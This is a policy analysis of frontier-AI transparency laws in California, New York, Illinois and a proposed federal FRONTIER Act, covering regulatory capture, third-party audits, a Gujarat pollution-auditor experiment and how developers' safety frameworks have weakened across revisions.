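The lobbying very probably helped weaken the law, but it is unproven that capture explains the loss of the audits. The bill as introduced had never won a vote, so it is a poor baseline, and the public record doesn't show who wanted the audits removed. San Francisco Public Press reports that California's law also lost its audits, in late amendments that followed objections from industry lobbyists. The public record doesn't show who asked for that change either. Even the critics' account describes weak capture, because New Yorkers will still learn more under the amended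 act than they would without it.

Illinois kept its audits even though NetChoice and two other trade groups opposed them as premature. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed that bill. Anyone who accuses "industry" of capturing a law should therefore name the companies, especially when the leading developers and their trade associations want different things. In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the act's other sponsor, introduced a bill in May 2026 to bring back yearly outside verification.

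### The charge against Anthropic

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the opposite accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

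Thresholds are the best reply to the concern that transparency rules keep startups out of the market. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and none to startups that build products on somebody else's model. Few startups could afford to train a frontier model anyway. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

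Sacks's claim about the frenzy is also hard to reconcile with the bill counts. MultiState counted well over 1,000 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2025, but only a handful each session concern catastrophic risks from frontier models, according to its *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Sacks could show that Anthropic tried to influence SB 53, because it spent $200,000 on lobbying. He would still need to show that the law left the public worse off and that Anthropic intended to burden its rivals.

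A narrower version of the charge is more plausible. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, which costs them little and forces competitors to match them. A consensus standard could easily have this effect, and it would hurt mid-sized developers rather than startups. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is about 1% of revenue for a company just above California's revenue threshold, but 0.01% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Whether this harms the public depends on the practice being codified. A law can reasonably require every developer to pay for useful safety tests, even if the market leader favors the requirement.

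*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers are probably not the main danger. It says that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulation to keep competitors out, while lawyers, health care companies, the media and other groups whose income AI threatens could try to sway a central regulator. This argument is stronger for a regulator with power over how people use AI than for one that collects safety reports.

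People also tend to see capture when they lose. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* examined 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. Interest groups in the same proceeding disagreed about whether it was captured, even when they defined capture the same way, and those that had not got what they wanted were more likely to say it was. This is a reason for some caution about the accusation from Sacks, a venture capitalist who opposed the state laws, and about complaints from the safety advocates who lost in New York.

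### Whether flexible standards are easier to capture

Companies can try to influence a flexible standard each time it is revised, but they can also influence a fixed rule when it is written. In the weeks before SB 53 passed, a late amendment changed its list of reportable incidents so that developers have to report the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury. Whoever wanted this change needed to succeed only once, and New York then copied it. Carpenter and Moss note that once a statute favours an industry, it is extremely hard for others to steer the agency back towards the public interest.

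Regulators can also use their discretion to favour the companies they regulate. In 1975 Donald Baker, a Justice Department antitrust official, told a Senate hearing that regulators with broad discretion had generally done so. He was talking about the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' access to routes. Carpenter and Moss consider the board probably the closest American case to a full demonstration of regulatory capture, but they find that even there the industry's role is hard to prove.

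Whether the public spends less time under a captured rule with a flexible standard than with a fixed one depends on how often officials notice and correct the capture. A rough calculation with invented probabilities illustrates this. Suppose companies have a 30% chance of capturing a fixed rule when legislators write it, and nobody amends it for ten years. On average, the public then spends three years under a captured rule. A flexible standard comes up for revision every year, and companies have a 10% chance of capturing it each time. If officials have a 50% chance each year of correcting a captured standard, the public spends an average of about 1.6 of the ten years under one. If that chance is only 10%, the average rises to 3.2 years, slightly longer than under the fixed rule.

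Capture of a flexible standard is hard to notice. Changing a statute takes a recorded vote, but "best practice" can weaken when an official reissues guidance or a few companies rewrite their frameworks. There may also be nobody in the industry to object. Competitors shut out by a rule can hire lawyers to fight it, but a looser reporting standard saves every developer money. Flexible standards are therefore easier to capture unless the law makes each change visible and gives somebody outside the industry a reason to challenge it.

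### When competitors agree on practice

Companies can also get into legal trouble by forming a consensus. American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that cheap engineering would be unsafe, but the Court would not accept a defence that competition itself was dangerous.

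Subscribers to four chatbots used similar reasoning on September 18, 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would give paying customers less for their money. Their main evidence is that Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown on September 12, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs called on the government to support a global slowdown in automated AI development.

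The complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, argues that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement, not just that four people expressed similar opinions. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work.

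An agreement to publish the same test results is much less risky than an agreement to slow down, because better information usually helps customers. But a developers' forum could stray into riskier subjects, such as how long to hold back a model or which results they will all withhold. Companies may also respond to the suit by not meeting at all, which would leave the law with no consensus to adopt.

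The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, according to AP's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). A statute can have each developer describe its practices to the agency separately, and have the agency decide which practices every developer must follow. This would lower the antitrust risk, because the law generally protects companies that petition the government, and it would take the final decision away from the industry.

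### Safeguards for the people who define best practice

Shutting companies out would be a mistake. *Regulatory capture and quality*, a mathematical model of lobbying, concludes that making a regulator immune to influence is not generally the best policy, because the hope of influencing a decision gives companies a reason to supply useful information. Frontier developers have information that nobody else can supply, so regulators should consult them without letting them decide.

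**Balanced membership** is the remedy when developers, or people who depend on them, hold most of the votes. Makers of steel electrical conduit once recruited 230 people to join a private fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. The proposal failed by four votes, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused the steel companies antitrust immunity, even though many states adopt the code as law. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies, has traditionally limited any one interest group to a third of the members on safety standards. An AI committee could use the same limit, but it should count a professor whose laboratory is funded by a developer as part of that developer's group, and it should close its membership list well before each vote.

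The law should require the committee to **publish dissent**, including the vote, the minority's reasons and the agency's reply, because a committee whose decisions are always unanimous probably isn't recording its disagreements. Members could leave confidential test results out of these statements and still say how they voted. The committee should also publish drafts and the changes that each company requested. Outsiders can only guess who asked for the late amendments to California's SB 53, because legislative officials declined to release any documents showing this.

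Members from outside the industry need money and computing power, or the seats will go to people the developers support. New York will charge large developers a fee to fund its new office, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. A legislature could use part of such a fee for **public funding of outside experts**. A compulsory fee gives companies less leverage than a grant they can withdraw, as long as they have no say in who receives the money. Outsiders also need to be involved early. One European interviewee told Wei and colleagues that the period before anyone drafts a proposal may matter most, because it determines what the draft looks like.

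If each revision of the standard drops an item and none adds one, the law needs minimum requirements that only the legislature can lower. Minimum requirements are easier to write for disclosure than for safety methods. The statute can make the basic headings for test results permanent, while the tests change as often as necessary. The agency can protect practices that go beyond the minimum by keeping each one on its list until the agency publishes evidence that another practice works better. In the example of the five companies, outside testing would then stay on the list after the third company dropped it.

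Expiry dates deal with the opposite problem, in which a method stays on the approved list because companies have already paid for it. The drafter has to be careful that the approval of a method expires and not the reporting duty itself. If the duty lapsed after five years, companies could escape it by delaying its renewal. When a method's approval lapses instead, developers who relied on it have to explain and justify their methods in full until the agency approves a replacement, so they would want the agency to act quickly.

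## Having outsiders check the disclosures

Whoever sets the standard, someone other than the developer has to check whether the developer meets it. Outsiders can do a compliance audit to establish whether the developer does what it promised in its safety framework. They can also do an adequacy assessment to judge whether the framework would keep the risk acceptably low if fully followed.

A developer with a weak framework can easily pass a compliance audit. If it promises only that its specialists will consider a range of safeguards, the auditor can confirm compliance with little more than the minutes of one meeting. Someone assessing adequacy would ask which safeguards the specialists chose and whether those safeguards work.

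### Yearly compliance audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only state that requires an audit, since New York's legislators removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act before it passed. Illinois's act, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the results. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state can accept compliance with a federal regime instead, but only if that regime also includes independent audits.

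According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, the auditor has to say whether the developer "substantially complied" and explain each deviation. A company that kept 19 of its 20 commitments might count as substantially compliant even if the one it broke was its commitment to test for bioweapons. Readers will therefore learn more from the list of deviations than from the verdict, unless the company redacts the list.

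Auditors must also follow generally accepted auditing standards. Accountants have these, but standards for assessing frontier AI are still at an early stage, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The first auditors in Illinois will probably have to work out much of the method themselves.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of check, depending on the developer's size. The financial thresholds apply to totals over the previous 36 months.

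| Tier | Who is in it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | None |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Yearly compliance audit, plus ongoing adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO |

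The revenue threshold for the large tier is far below California's $500 million a year, so the tier would include a well-funded laboratory that has only begun to sell its products.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that under the June draft of the legislation, a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would have done both the compliance audit and the harder assessment for every large developer. IAPP's *A view from DC* reported that this would happen twice a year. The July bill exempts smaller developers from the harder assessment, but nobody would license their compliance auditors.

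The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires the IVO to report at least every six months to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do about any problems, and the IVO has seven more days to say whether that is enough. If the IVO later decides that a favorable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days.

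### A benchmark that verifiers would fill in

The IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

Verifiers would supply most of the content. To get a license, an applicant submits a plan listing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, how it would prescribe corrections, and how it would keep its methods current. The Under Secretary, advised by expert panels, must find every element of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary also issues rules that set minimum requirements for assessments. Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, likes this arrangement because it keeps a single public standard while letting competing verifiers improve their methods.

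Competing verifiers could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a hypothetical model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of catastrophe is below 2% a year. A verifier that puts the chance at 0.5% would pass the model, and one that puts it at 5% would fail it. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to say which verifier is right.

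Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, the benchmark wouldn't require worthwhile safeguards once a model's benefits outweigh its risk. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, and the model passes. It would pass even without a safeguard that costs $100 million a year and might halve that chance, preventing $5 billion of expected harm a year. Drafters could fix this by also requiring any safeguard that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

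### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensing private verifiers for AI comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who first proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry standards leave value judgments to people whom voters can't hold to account. Under their proposal, the government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit would draw engineers and investors into building better methods of oversight.

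They expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because any regulator that misses the government's targets would lose its license. This could work for cars, since officials can count accidents. But catastrophes are so rare that a careful verifier and a careless one might have identical records for years. Officials would then struggle to stop verifiers from competing on leniency.

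Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market with only two or three developers may be too small to support competing regulators, and that private regulators may help their customers cheat. They cite the credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis had protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight.

The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs similar protection. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO that assessed the model, but only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few small organizations would risk a lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster. But the bill's section on verification sets fines only for developers, so a lenient IVO would mainly have to worry about losing its license.

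### The Gujarat experiment

Under both the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays the outsider who checks it. A verifier known for finding that developers fall short may soon have no clients. The best evidence on how much this matters, and what might fix it, comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a two-year study of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

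From 1996, Gujarat required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private firm to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

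The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
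4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors, who falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The gap between audits and back-checks was especially wide for particulates, a form of air pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but back-checks found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit.

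Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

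The state's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit at least tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was slightly over.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they didn't randomize its timing. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the effect might fade over time if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

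### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest applies to audits of frontier AI. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its auditor. The remedy applies only in part, because it relied on emissions that a second team could measure with the same equipment.

Compliance audits for AI are fairly repeatable. A second auditor can use the same records to establish whether a promised test took place before release. Another team can also rerun a test of a model's capabilities if the developer has kept the exact version and settings.

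Officials can't grade an adequacy assessment against a correct answer, because there isn't one. Rewarding verifiers for agreeing with each other would encourage them to guess what the others will say. Officials could still check whether a verifier ran the tests it planned and whether the evidence it cited supports its conclusion.

The fall in emissions also depended on a regulator that punished the worst polluters. The FRONTIER Act would fine a very large developer for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or respond to its report, but not expressly for ignoring its recommendations. The Under Secretary's rules could require some corrections, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, a developer could receive a damning report, respond within 14 days and change nothing, although it would have to publish a summary of the findings.

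### The bill's protections against leniency

| Change tested in Gujarat | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Developer chooses | Developer chooses |
| Flat pay from a central pool | Developer pays, but not according to results | Same rule for compliance audits; conflict-of-interest and funding-disclosure rules for IVOs |
| Random back-checks | None | Under Secretary may order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" findings |
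| Bonus for accuracy | None | None, but an IVO can lose its license |

Banning pay that depends on an audit's results doesn't stop a developer from hiring a friendlier auditor the next year. Most of the FRONTIER Act's other protections, such as licensing and technical qualifications, resemble safeguards that Gujarat already had when 29% of readings were false.

Two of the bill's protections look stronger. First, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if a model the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a reason to put their doubts in writing. Second, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. The Office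 of Representative Trahan says these reports would include recommendations to preserve that independence. Congress would still have to act on any problem the reports exposed.

A drafter could bring the bill closer to what worked in Gujarat by having the agency assign an IVO to each developer and pay the IVOs from a fund that all very large developers contribute to. Illinois already divides its agency's administrative costs among large developers, so a shared fund would be a modest extension. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as IVOs would here.

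The back-check rate would need to be higher than in Gujarat because there would be so few reports. If the agency checked 20% of reports at random, an IVO with one client and two reports a year would have about a 26% chance of going three years without a back-check. If the agency checked half, the chance would be less than 2%. The law should also require a different IVO to do the check, since the bill would let the Under Secretary leave it to the developer to obtain one.

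### Whether enough qualified auditors exist

According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI auditing in the full sense did not yet exist in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had no more access to models than ordinary users did. The evaluators mainly tested what models could do and seldom examined how companies made safety decisions. They also depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

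Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. They count a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, among the first audits at this level. The second level requires more confidential information and covers the company as a whole, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Several of the paper's authors work at METR and similar groups. These groups could gain business from mandatory audits, but they are also well placed to know what evaluators lack.

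Illinois will probably find enough auditors. Starting in 2028, it will need only a handful of compliance audits a year, and an accounting firm could do most of the work with help from technical specialists.

The FRONTIER Act would need several competing organizations that understand biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and can show they are independent of the AI industry. Many people with this expertise have worked for a developer. Hadfield and Clark note, for example, that METR's founder came from OpenAI. If the Under Secretary interprets independence strictly, few applicants will qualify. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors. They also suggest that auditors pool their expertise, which the bill would allow by letting IVOs use subcontractors.

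Very large developers wouldn't have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. Developers therefore wouldn't be required to hire an IVO before one was available, but if nobody qualified for a license, the requirement would never start. If only one organization qualified, developers couldn't shop around for leniency, but the Under Secretary would hesitate to revoke the only license. The first GAO report would be due a year after the bill became law, before any developer had to hire an IVO. If GAO found too few IVOs, Congress could pay for CAISI to do the assessments until, say, three organizations held licenses.

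## Judging whether published disclosures are improving

An audit can show whether a developer kept its promises, but not whether those promises are getting stronger or weaker. This matters a lot under a flexible standard, because practice can change while the text of the law stays the same. The only way to detect such changes in the promises is to compare documents published on different dates.

### Comparing two versions of a framework

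Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, made the most detailed comparison so far. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Anyone with two documents and a spreadsheet can use a simplified version of the method:

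1. List every commitment in the older version, one per row, before reading the newer one. Otherwise it is easy to score only what the new version emphasizes.
2. Find each commitment in the newer version and record whether it is unchanged, stronger, weaker, gone or moved to another document. Zhu ignores rewording and counts a change only if it affects the commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how firm the duty is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" counts.
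3. Count new commitments separately.
4. Read the company's own explanation last, and mark which of the changes a reader would have learned about from it.

Google DeepMind's 2025 revision shows why the last step matters. One of its danger thresholds had been AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new version says only "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is harder to test, although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

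The third step matters because companies can add to a framework while weakening or removing its existing promises. Across the twelve revisions, Zhu found 173 new commitments and fewer than 80 strengthened ones, but 230 that companies had weakened, removed or moved elsewhere. Someone who judged the documents by length would have seen steady improvement. Meta's April 2026 revision added 57 commitments, far more than any other revision. It also changed the response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", although Meta still promises to hold such a model back unless it has strong evidence that the mitigations work.

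Zhu's main finding is that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them. The scoring rule raises this figure because it counts a commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another as weaker. Without those mixed cases, the figure is 70%. If new commitments are included in the total, about 48% of all material changes weakened a commitment.

Companies gave some explanation for eight of the revisions. In those explanations, they clearly identified 36% of the material changes, named only the general type of change for another 34%, and left out 30%. They did not clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. But they omitted the two at nearly the same rate, so the usual problem is a vague mention, such as "sharpened", rather than an omission.

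These figures on explanations are less reliable than the ones on direction. Zhu had Claude models do much of the coding, and no other person coded the documents independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments, they mostly agreed with Zhu about whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker, but they agreed much less about how clearly the company had announced the change. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies Zhu scored.

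A law could make this work much easier. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. A marked-up copy showing every edit provides most of this information. Anthropic has published one for most of its recent revisions. For the one revision Zhu traced in full, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries clearly identified only three. The justification SB 53 requires explains why a framework changed but may not list what changed.

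### What the published scores measure

Several groups score companies' disclosures, but changes in their scores may not reliably show whether disclosures are improving. The longest series of scores is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published three times.

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score out of 100 | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
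| 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies; researchers' own searches for six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change of method. Companies could use their reports to publish things they had never disclosed, and on average they did so for 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The fall is also hard to interpret, because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rewrote many of the indicators and scored a different group of companies. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), said later editions would adjust the indicators as the field changed. These changes keep the index relevant but make its average score a poor measure of progress.

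Differences between companies are more informative, since they all faced the same new test. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. The best evidence of decline is a specific fact that a company used to publish and no longer does. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Most of the index covers subjects such as training data, computing power and how people use the models, so the average score could fall even if reporting on catastrophic risk improved.

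*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33% and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best-scoring practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was largest in governance, where the scores were 20% and 75%.

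Those scores are based on what companies write down. Stelling and colleagues say their criteria check whether a process exists, not whether it is good, so a developer can earn credit for a danger threshold that is far too high. A developer can also ignore what it wrote. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Conversely, a company with careful internal practices but a short document would score badly.

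The newest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, looking at model behaviour and governance as well as documents. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. The institute kept most indicators stable, but it added a new reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Reviewers also chose their own weights, so a small change in a grade doesn't necessarily mean the company changed.

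Every rubric builds in a view of what good practice is. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, because Meta described its threat scenarios in more detail and DeepMind used more discretionary wording. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked DeepMind above Meta. Mistral, which came last in the index, told AFP that the index's framework didn't suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection serves Mistral's interests, but a regulator that used such a rubric to measure progress would have to answer it. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found only one earlier source that proposed criteria for judging frameworks, so a standard rubric has had little time to develop.

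METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets out extracts from twelve companies' policies side by side and counts how many policies contain each of nine elements, without grading them. All twelve described measures for safe deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The nine elements are a good starting list for the first step of a comparison. But a count doesn't distinguish a firm promise to halt from a heavily qualified one, so it would barely reflect most of the changes that Zhu found.

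### Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. The older version relied mainly on thresholds set in advance. If a model reached one, Anthropic had to have specified safeguards in place, and in some cases pause training until it did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also relies more on regular Risk Reports, where Anthropic explains the dangers of its models and why it is going ahead. Anthropic says it publishes these every three to six months and that outside reviewers can examine them. The new version keeps some thresholds, including for chemical and biological weapons and for automated research.

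Here are five of the changes that Zhu traced:

| Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Did Anthropic's explanation identify the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training a comparably capable model until the required security is in place | Delay development as needed, but only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead | Yes |
| Delete a model's weights in certain security situations | Removed | Yes, as part of a general loosening |
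| Reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of further improvements | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Partly; it gave the new schedule but not the loss of the compute trigger |
| Keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards | Removed | No |
| Plan security audits, including tests by renowned outside experts | Moved to the compliance framework, in more general terms | No |

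Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 existing commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. Its explanation ran to more than 14,000 words but gave no indication of 27 of those 86 changes. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy of this revision, the largest it has made.

Anthropic's main reason was that its old promises had become unrealistic for one company acting alone. It said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher capability levels, and to make commitments that were "difficult but still achievable". This reasoning has some merit, since openly withdrawing a promise the company expects to break is more honest than waiting. Stelling and colleagues cite the announcement as proof that a company can explain a major change in public.

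The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized the industry's retreat from pledges to pause as a "moving goalpost", and the institute's first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse the change. The strength of their case is that a threshold commits a company before it knows what it would lose by stopping. A company writes a Risk Report after the model exists, when competitors are close and it has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable. If the company never said what would make it stop, even an excellent report can't show that it broke a commitment.

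The old pause commitment was weaker than this argument suggests, though. Version 2.2 already said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. In version 2.0, published in 2024, Anthropic had dropped a general commitment to pause whenever safety measures fell behind, promising instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's explanation of version 2.0.

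Version 3 is therefore probably better as disclosure, because it tells readers more, and more often, about how Anthropic weighs its risks. It is clearly worse as a commitment, because it makes fewer promises that readers can hold the company to. A single score that averaged disclosure and commitment would hide this difference.

By July 8 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2, and the latest AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence before version 3.4 came out. Reviewers should state which version they scored, because an annual review will often describe one that the company has already replaced.

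### Promises that depend on competitors

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own promises conditional on what competitors do. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's list of changes mentioned the clause. The company also said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce any adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

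OpenAI's condition is easier for outsiders to check than Anthropic's. A rival's release is public, although the rival's safeguards may be hard to assess. Anthropic's duty to delay lasts until it no longer believes it has a significant lead, and outsiders can't observe that belief. But Anthropic's clause covers development as well as deployment, so it applies earlier.

The argument for such clauses is that if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, a careful company that holds back can lose customers without making anyone much safer. Stelling and colleagues cite a version of this argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They also report the worry that the clauses could lower standards everywhere. Suppose one developer releases a model without filters against bioweapons questions. A second developer then drops its filters because the first has none, and a third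 drops its own, citing both. The second and third can each say that they added little to the existing risk, but the industry has gone from two well-protected models to none. Even if the first developer later adds filters, attackers can still use the other two models.

These clauses also expose a gap in SB 53. A developer must justify material changes to its framework, but not its use of an exception the framework already contains. OpenAI's promise to announce an adjustment closes this gap for OpenAI, as long as the promise stays in its framework. A drafter could require every developer to give notice when it relaxes a safeguard because of a competitor's conduct, and to name the safeguard and the competing system.

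### The first year of SB 53

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and xAI issued a new framework on December 30. Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind revised theirs between February and April, and OpenAI added a separate Frontier Governance Framework on May 28. All of these companies had published frameworks before the law required them to.

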